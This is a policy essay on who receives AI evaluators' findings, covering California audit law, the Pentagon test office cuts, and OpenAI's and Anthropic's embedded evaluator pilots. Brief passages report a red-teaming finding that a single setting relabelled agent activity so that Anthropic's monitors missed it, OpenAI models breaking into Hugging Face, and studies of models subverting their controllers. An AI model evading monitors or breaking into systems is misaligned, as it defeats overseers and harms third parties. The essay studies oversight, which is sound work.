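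AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that date, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company within the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but legislators removed that rule.

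Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, which doesn't have to show it to its board or the state. The report must suggest a remedy for each fault where appropriate, and it must list any important gaps in the auditor's access. That list would have given METR a standard place to record that it had tested o3 in a hurry.

On November 18, California officials recommended mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting. They also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law. If legislators adopt them, evaluators could have a recipient for their findings that can stop a dangerous system, but they would still need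 a way to report to it directly.

### Would a federal law replace the state rules?

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require transparency and outside audits from frontier developers nationwide, and would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on transparency, audits or incident reporting. The bill had not advanced by September 10, according to MLex (2026). Newsom was still criticising the lack of federal oversight when California published its recommendations in November.

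A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee auditing organisations. Federal licensing could spare developers from having to meet different audit standards in different states. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws while continuing to ask for national standards. But a federal law that overrode state rules before its own audits were working could leave officials with less information than they have now. The Illinois law takes a less risky approach by letting developers comply through designated federal rules that are at least equivalent to its own.

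### Evaluators inside government

Government evaluators can report to a minister without going through a developer. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its secretary of state. Ministers set it up without a statute, so no law gave Parliament a right to its findings. A parliamentary committee can call ministers and officials to give evidence, but it first has to know what to ask about.

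The institute can publish research under its own name, and in 2024 it planned to release selected evaluation results without proprietary, sensitive or security-related details. It depends largely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to respect their wishes about publication.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. That year it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which it could download without permission. American developers let it test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on the developers for access and has to protect their secrets. The department created the centre without a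 statute requiring it to send its findings to Congress.

The administration promised another system of voluntary assessments in a June 2026 executive order, but critics objected to its decision to keep the details private, according to MLex. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have any consequences.

Like the Pentagon's test director, both institutes have technical staff and work under a politician who may not welcome their findings. The director's position is much stronger, however. The director is entitled to the military's test records and reports to Congress before full production, whereas the institutes have to negotiate for access and their ministers can keep a finding from legislators. In one respect the institutes are better placed, because their ministers aren't buying the system under test and lose less if it fails. But a government trying to attract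 AI investment may want to avoid a public dispute with a leading developer.

### A fuller audit, with a fuller report

In January 2026, 48 researchers proposed a private auditing profession for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would see confidential records, interview staff and choose their own methods, and they could widen an audit when they found a new problem.

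The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches current best practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The researchers recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

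The company's board and executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public could get a summary or redacted version. This is better than the Illinois arrangement because at least one recipient outside management would see everything. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each conclusion would depend on stated assumptions and would lapse if they no longer held, for instance because the company had changed the model.

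To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the researchers proposed standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor. A nonprofit like the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

The proposal's contributors included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could gain work and influence from it. That is a reason for caution about their estimates of its benefits, but few people have more experience of what developers withhold.

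### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Under most of these plans, the developer still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on alternatives. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already described one, in which leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10–50 million, similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors.

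The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

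Central funding left NASA's software verifiers exposed to budget cuts at headquarters. A voluntary AI fund would be similarly vulnerable, since a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing, or keep paying but refuse access to its next model. Governments could prevent both by making contributions and access compulsory, and the percentage would still let the fund grow with the industry.

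### Capture, cost, leaks and immature methods

Even an evaluator with secure funding may become too close to the companies it examines. California legislators have been grappling with conflicts of interest, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledged that some assessors may come from AI companies and still own shares in them, or hope to work there later. They proposed combining the fund with professional rules, rotation of assessors and a second person to check important decisions. Rotation would weaken personal ties, but a new assessor would need time to learn how a company works, and there may be too few specialists to rotate.

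Money is a smaller obstacle for developers than for governments. The proposed contribution would be a two-thousandth of a developer's relevant capital spending. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) recorded an official estimate that just running that year's version of the auditor register would cost the state $5–10 million a year. Developers would also have to spend scarce staff time on each evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggested that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that a company could appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators. Neither would help much if a long test delayed a launch, and delay probably matters most to developers.

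Deeper access also increases the damage a leak could do. Evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can sometimes work out details of its design, and those with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might pass on useful knowledge without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues considered leaks unlikely and thought companies could manage the risk with temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run tests without copying the model. Banks and drug companies already open sensitive records to inspectors under similar controls. But some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

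BSA's objection that California was setting up audits before the necessary standards existed is harder to answer. A poor audit could be worse than none if customers or officials took it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues also worried that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They proposed starting with what auditors can already do, labelling the level of assurance clearly and funding research into the higher levels. This is convincing for reports of specific faults, since a jailbreak can be shown to work without an agreed standard, but less so for an overall verdict that a company is safe. Officials should treat such verdicts sceptically until the methods improve.

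## Cuts to the Pentagon's test office, 2025–2026

Most of the new AI laws and proposals deal with who is entitled to receive an evaluator's findings. The Pentagon's test director has had a legal duty to report to Congress since 1983 and has stronger protection than any AI evaluator. Congress had not weakened the director's independence or duty to report, but in May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut most of the director's staff, and in July 2026 the office removed its annual reports from its public website.

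### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's May 27 order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), left the office with 30 civilian positions, at most one senior executive and 15 military staff. Every other civilian employee was to get a dismissal notice within seven days, and the senior executives went on leave at once. Contractors had to stop work within the same week. After 60 days the director could ask for some contractors back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

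Before the cuts, the office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a lower count from a defence official at the time of the order, 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Measured against the 126 authorised positions, Hegseth cut the civilian staff by about three-quarters.

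Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most of that must have been in contracts, because removing 96 civilian positions would save that much only if each cost over $3 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the number of contract staff between 100 and 200. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that analysed test results for the office and managed the data. CBS News reported that the office cost about $377 million a year, so the expected saving was roughly 80% of its budget.

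The department gave two reasons for the cuts. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he argued in a video that the services would be able to move faster. Cutting redundant work would do no harm, but cutting work to gain speed meant accepting some risk. Hegseth acknowledged this in a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

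That argument is reasonable, because troops may be safer with a flawed weapon now than with a better one in five years. But it is a poor reason to test less, since troops who get a weapon early have more need to know what is wrong with it.

### Suspicions about Golden Dome

About a month before the order, the office added Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, to the list of programmes it would oversee. Days later, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, asked the office for a meeting, Bertrand reported for CNN in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. Officials said the team seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome.

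Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee, thought the cuts appeared retaliatory. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that they had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and were meant to remove duplication.

The timing is suspicious, but the evidence of a motive comes from anonymous officials, at least one of whom seems to have worked for the office. Musk's team was also cutting staff across the government, so the office might have lost people anyway. The department could have strengthened its case by publishing its internal study. It confirmed in August 2025 that Musk's team had taken part in the review. But by May 2026 it had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter from two members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

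One of the office's main legal protections is that a President who removes the director must give Congress the reasons. Whatever the motive, that rule did not apply here, because Hegseth removed most of the director's staff instead.

### What GAO found

For *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO examined the effects of the order between January and June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials from the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the department's personnel service. They also studied documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

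By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorised civilian positions, but the recovery was uneven.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May column accounts for only 89 of the 126 original positions. The other 37 were presumably in parts of the office that no longer exist. The cyber staff lost one position overall, while the staff who oversee tanks, artillery and other land weapons lost 14 of 19.

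The list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian position in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

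The staff who assess individual programmes, called action officers, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. When work stopped on the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

The office lost senior posts as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). After the order, lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' roles alongside their own work. Evaluators with the right to attend a meeting still have to persuade the generals there, and GAO found that the senior posts had helped make the services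 take the office seriously.

### Fast-track weapons and undocumented shortfalls

The office's coverage is thinnest for weapons on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the services develop and field equipment without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The law does not explicitly require the director to oversee them. Action officers worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational tests, as well as live-fire tests, which check how well a weapon and its crew survive attack.

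Part of this gap probably predates the cuts. Congress already thought the coverage too thin in fiscal year 2024, when it gave the office $10.6 million to expand it. The office now has far fewer people to do that, and the services are starting more fast-track programmes. A manager whose programme is not on the list may not have the second audience described in the earlier worked example.

GAO passed on a warning that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls related to effectiveness, suitability, survivability, or lethality". Congress had a finding on the Osprey to weigh against the Marines' objections, but if nobody independent examines a weapon, its shortfalls may go undocumented and Congress may have no finding to consider.

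This warning comes largely from action officers, who have an interest in a bigger office. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault and acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. However, one year is too short to expect many such cases, and auditors have difficulty counting undocumented faults.

GAO made no formal recommendations. It suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts. It also raised the possibility of more secure workspace and of a government-run store of test data, which would prevent the end of a contract from cutting off access again.

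### Congress objects

Republicans as well as Democrats objected to the cuts. Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, called the decision "surprising". Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and to provide resources for contracts with federally funded research centres.

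In January 2026 congressional negotiators agreed on $336 million for the Pentagon's test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Capaccio, in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, reported that they also wanted a detailed account of the cuts within two months of the spending bill becoming law. This instruction was in an accompanying statement and was not legally binding. The account had not arrived by May. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

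The new requirement has the same weakness as the old one, which entitled the director to "sufficient" staff. The department can claim that 30 people are sufficient, and Congress has no agreed number to prove otherwise. The EU's AI Code similarly promises evaluators "appropriate" access. A minimum number of staff or testing days would be cruder, and sometimes wrong, but outsiders could easily see violations.

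### The public reports disappear

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relayed a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, to use the collection. The law prevents other officials from editing the director's reports to Congress, but in this case the director restricted access to them.

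The department said it removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons. This is a real concern, since facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, and AI makes them easier to combine. But foreign governments had already had up to 25 years to copy the old reports. The removal was also incomplete. POGO (2026) found that on August 17 anyone who had the files' web addresses could still open them.

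Reports not yet published are a better test of the department's argument, because adversaries don't have them. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, suggested a less drastic solution during an earlier period when reports were missing from the website. He told the Center for Public Integrity that the law lets the director put sensitive details in a classified version. Journalists and members of the public could still get printed copies then.

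On August 12 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. They also sent 26 questions to answer by August 26, including requests for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate, the criteria for dropping programmes from the list, and the names of any military or industry representatives who had helped choose them. The two had already written in October 2025, after what the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) called the Pentagon's refusal to explain the cuts.

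Their letter cited the requirement for an unclassified annual report without distribution controls. That rule governs the version sent to Congress, so the department could argue that it does not apply to the website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) cited a second law, which requires the department to publish the reports it must send to Congress. POGO's argument is stronger, unless the department can rely on an exception.

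On August 31 POGO published its own archive of the annual reports and oversight lists. This largely solves the problem for old reports, but POGO can't archive future reports it never sees. The public lost another source in July, when the Pentagon blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in two decades, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

### Does it matter if Congress still gets the reports?

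Defenders of the cuts can reasonably argue that the essential part of the system has survived, because the director can still go straight to the Secretary and Congress must still get a report before full production. DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026, ten months after the order, and the report still appears to have been critical. FlightGlobal reported that it described continuing problems in several Navy aircraft programmes, and that the office would keep overseeing a version of the Osprey because changes to its gearboxes and other parts were still pending.

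Congress is also the most powerful reader because it controls the money. Its version of the annual report must be free of distribution controls, so a committee could apparently publish the report itself. But the public would then depend on a legislator wanting to publish it. Outside readers can matter even when the officials in charge have the same document, as did the journalist who knew the Osprey report so well in 2000.

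The claim of duplication is partly true, since the services run most operational tests themselves. However, the office exists to provide a second opinion. In the Osprey's case, an official trying to eliminate overlap could easily have cut the more accurate of the two assessments.

The surviving rights therefore protect the reports the office can still produce, but they do not ensure that it examines enough weapons or that anyone outside government can read the results. An AI evaluator could lose influence in the same way without any change to its reporting line. For example, OpenAI could promise to send every outside report to its Safety and Security Committee, then halve the time evaluators had with each model. The committee would receive the same number of reports, but they would contain less. A list of gaps like the one in California's AB 1405 would at least reveal the reduction if it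 also covered time and staff.

The next defence bill may restore some of the office's standing. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but the Senate had not passed its own by early August. Bill Sponsor's listing of the House bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors, whose loss of rank GAO had raised with Congress. The House voted eight days before the reports disappeared from the website, so its bill could not have been a response to their removal.

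## Evaluators embedded in AI companies and their route to the board

The Pentagon's testers kept their legal rights in 2025 but lost most of their staff. Over the next year, some outside evaluators of AI became embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and can use some of its internal systems, read some of its records and, in some cases, talk to its staff. They had never had this access before, and no law entitled them to it.

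The METR researcher who played the part of a misbehaving model at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault found during the three-week visit that an outsider would have struggled to find. Anthropic's monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors missed it.

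In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, sent staff to OpenAI to study how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to more visits, six days in all, partly to address limitations that the evaluators had identified in earlier versions of their report.

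### The pledges of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for involving evaluators earlier in development. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first and most detailed promise. He committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, whatever its rivals did. The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Amodei considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they announce.

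The promise was also part of a larger plan. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that company leaders were calling for developers to pace their work on the most capable models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. A company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same, and evaluators inside each company could eventually check this.

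Sam Altman then pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, a much weaker commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also posted about it.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says the principles included time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. That delay is reasonable for a fault that attackers could exploit, provided the delay has a time limit.

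OpenAI had also made commitments under the White House accord, and it presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge. If the agreements satisfy the accord but fall short of the pledge, the accord requires considerably less than employee-like access.

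### The conditions evaluators asked for

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The signatories wanted every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators on at least these terms:

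1. **Independence.** Frontier developers don't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, discloses conflicts of interest and accepts no reward that depends on its findings.
2. **Several points of view.** A developer hosts more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
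3. **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The developer can redact only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators can also communicate promptly and without filtering with the board and other oversight bodies.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection against lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
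5. **Access.** Evaluators can see what the developer's own highly privileged employees would see in a comparable assessment, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can talk privately to relevant staff.

Some signatories stood to gain from these terms, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. The terms are still sensible, because each addresses a problem that evaluators, or auditors before them, had already faced.

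The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, which the signatories cited as an example of terms that the industry could codify and enforce. METR's Frontier Risk Report was an early use of it. A common standard makes evaluations easier to compare. A reader who knows that one team had full records and another had a few selected files can weigh their reassuring conclusions accordingly.

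The third condition would let evaluators report to the board unfiltered, but none of the five requires the board to respond. Charnock and colleagues went further, recommending that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it planned to adopt and how, with regular updates on its progress.

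This would be a duty to respond, and the updates would show when a company had accepted a recommendation but not carried it out, as Supermicro did with the recommendation about its finance chief. Charnock and colleagues also propose eventually sending particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight has failed to deal with them.

Apollo Research also warned in its principles that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

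### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

Transluce's six-week pilot is the shortest of those with an announced length. From early December, Transluce staff work at OpenAI and review the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

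The evaluators can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The right to publish this is useful because an evaluator who can only report results cannot show which questions the developer prevented them from investigating. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

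The Forum's minimum conditions and Transluce's published terms compare as follows.

| Subject | Forum's minimum | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Route to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | The Safety and Security Committee gets the unredacted findings, and Transluce can contact it directly if other escalation fails |
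| Redaction | Time-limited and restricted to listed interests | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Money | No payment that depends on findings | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | No specific protection announced |

Transluce came fairly close to meeting the Forum's condition on the board but not its condition on access, and it acknowledged that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The committee will get everything Transluce finds, but Transluce may not be able to look everywhere it would like. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

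Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the people who control them. The team will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

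Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose to limit the first phase to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

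Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a chance to sell itself to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence. The work may well make models safer, but a team that helps repair a system is poorly placed to judge it afterwards. Congress banned auditors from designing their clients' financial computer systems for a similar reason.

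OpenAI has given up some control since 2025. Under its earlier contract excerpts, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Transluce now has editorial control, subject to redaction and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. An evaluator who needs approval may have to soften a conclusion to get a report published. Under the new terms, the evaluator can keep the conclusion and tell readers that some evidence is missing.

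### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish the finding if the logs proved it. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

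The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every casual remark. But asking for confirmation could expose the source. If only three people knew about the weekend, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked.

If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management may prefer to say nothing. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the committee in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

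NASA's technical authorities are supposed to seek out dissenters, but Apollo could do so only among employees whom OpenAI had approved or whose conversations OpenAI knew about. Charnock and colleagues noted that staff may also censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see, which a better contract would not entirely prevent.

### An adverse finding under Transluce's terms

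Suppose that in its third week, Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses 40 of 100 known cases of deception by an internal-only model and 15 of 100 by a model already on sale. OpenAI plans to launch the internal model in the fifth week, and Transluce's report is due after the sixth.

| Step | Who can delay the finding | Who can redact it | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce asks for more transcripts to confirm the fault | OpenAI, which decides on each request | Nobody yet | OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce can publish the refusal |
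| Transluce challenges a refusal | Its contact at OpenAI, then executives | Nobody yet | Both, but Transluce can go on to the committee |
| OpenAI reads the draft report | OpenAI, while it reviews the draft | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information | The launch team, which doesn't need Transluce's approval |
| The committee receives the full findings | The committee, until its members read them | Nobody | The committee, which has no announced duty to reply |
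| Transluce publishes its report | OpenAI, if a dispute over redactions drags on | The ban removes the internal model's 40 misses | OpenAI, though readers will know about the 15 misses |

The committee is the only body in the table that can halt the launch against the wishes of OpenAI's leaders. If it waited for the finished report, it would learn of the problem at least a week too late, so Transluce would have to contact it during the pilot.

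Transluce's published terms don't clearly let it take a warning about an imminent launch straight to the committee. The escalation steps are for disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions". A dispute goes first to the contact, then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, Transluce can raise "concerns" with the committee directly. A warning about an imminent launch is a concern, but it is not a dispute about working conditions. The terms would be stronger if they let evaluators report a dangerous finding to the committee immediately, without first going through a dispute over access.

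None of the published steps has a deadline. In this example, if the contact and the executive each took a week to answer, no time would be left before the launch, even if both acted in good faith. An auditor following Section 10A would need only two business days to escalate from the full board to the SEC.

A late report to the committee could still influence the launch. Executives would know in the fifth week that the committee was due to read the full findings soon afterwards. As in the first section's calculation, the prospect of a penalty could persuade them to delay, but only if they believed the committee would read the findings and act on them.

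The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would make publication depend on whether OpenAI launched the model. If it did, the model would no longer be internal-only, and Transluce could perhaps publish the 40 misses. If OpenAI kept the model for its own use, the public would learn only about the older model's 15 misses. OpenAI has good reasons to keep unreleased models secret from competitors, but some of the risks that most worry evaluators come from models that are never released.

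The older institutions have stronger arrangements than OpenAI. The Pentagon's test director must report to Congress before full production, a NASA project needs its technical authority's agreement to depart from an agency standard, and an audit committee hires the auditor and sets its fee. OpenAI can launch a model before Transluce reports to anyone, and it can depart from its own standards without an evaluator's agreement. It also announced the evaluators itself and approves the staff Transluce sends.

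### Anthropic's promise of permanent evaluators

Amodei promised ongoing access, which would avoid some of the problems with a short pilot. An evaluator who stays can check whether a fix still works after the next update, and can investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract. One on a fixed schedule may have to drop a surprising lead when time runs out.

Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They pointed to regulators that already keep inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently present at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, so an inspector who walks out stops production, whereas an AI company could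 carry on without its evaluators.

Evaluators who work alongside company staff for years may also befriend them, or start to share the company's view of which risks are normal. Charnock et al. suggested that the embedded team's colleagues outside the company should periodically review the team's findings. They also proposed cooling-off periods before an evaluator can take a job at a developer.

Permanent evaluators would take up a developer's staff time and expose more of its secrets. They need not delay launches much, because they can test saved versions of a model while training continues. This weakens the usual objection that outside scrutiny slows a company down, although a serious finding might still delay a launch.

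METR's outside work on Anthropic has already attracted attention beyond the company. In early November, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described concern in the field that companies might be nearing the point where AI builds more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation.

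### Criticism of the OpenAI pilots

OpenAI's announcement disappointed many safety researchers who had expected what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Von Arx thought conversations with staff mattered because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Messages can similarly show what a formal document might leave out, such as two engineers' doubts about a model their team approved. Messages also contain personal matters and commercial plans that evaluators don't need, so OpenAI had some reason to withhold unrestricted access, but it could have offered a supervised search of relevant channels.

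OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could ask OpenAI to confirm things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, argued that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

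The first of these replies is only partly convincing. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and AEF-1 was already in use. But nobody had much experience of running several embedded teams at once, and starting with limited access is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but insisted that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge, and he seems right on both points.

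### Apollo's complaint in December

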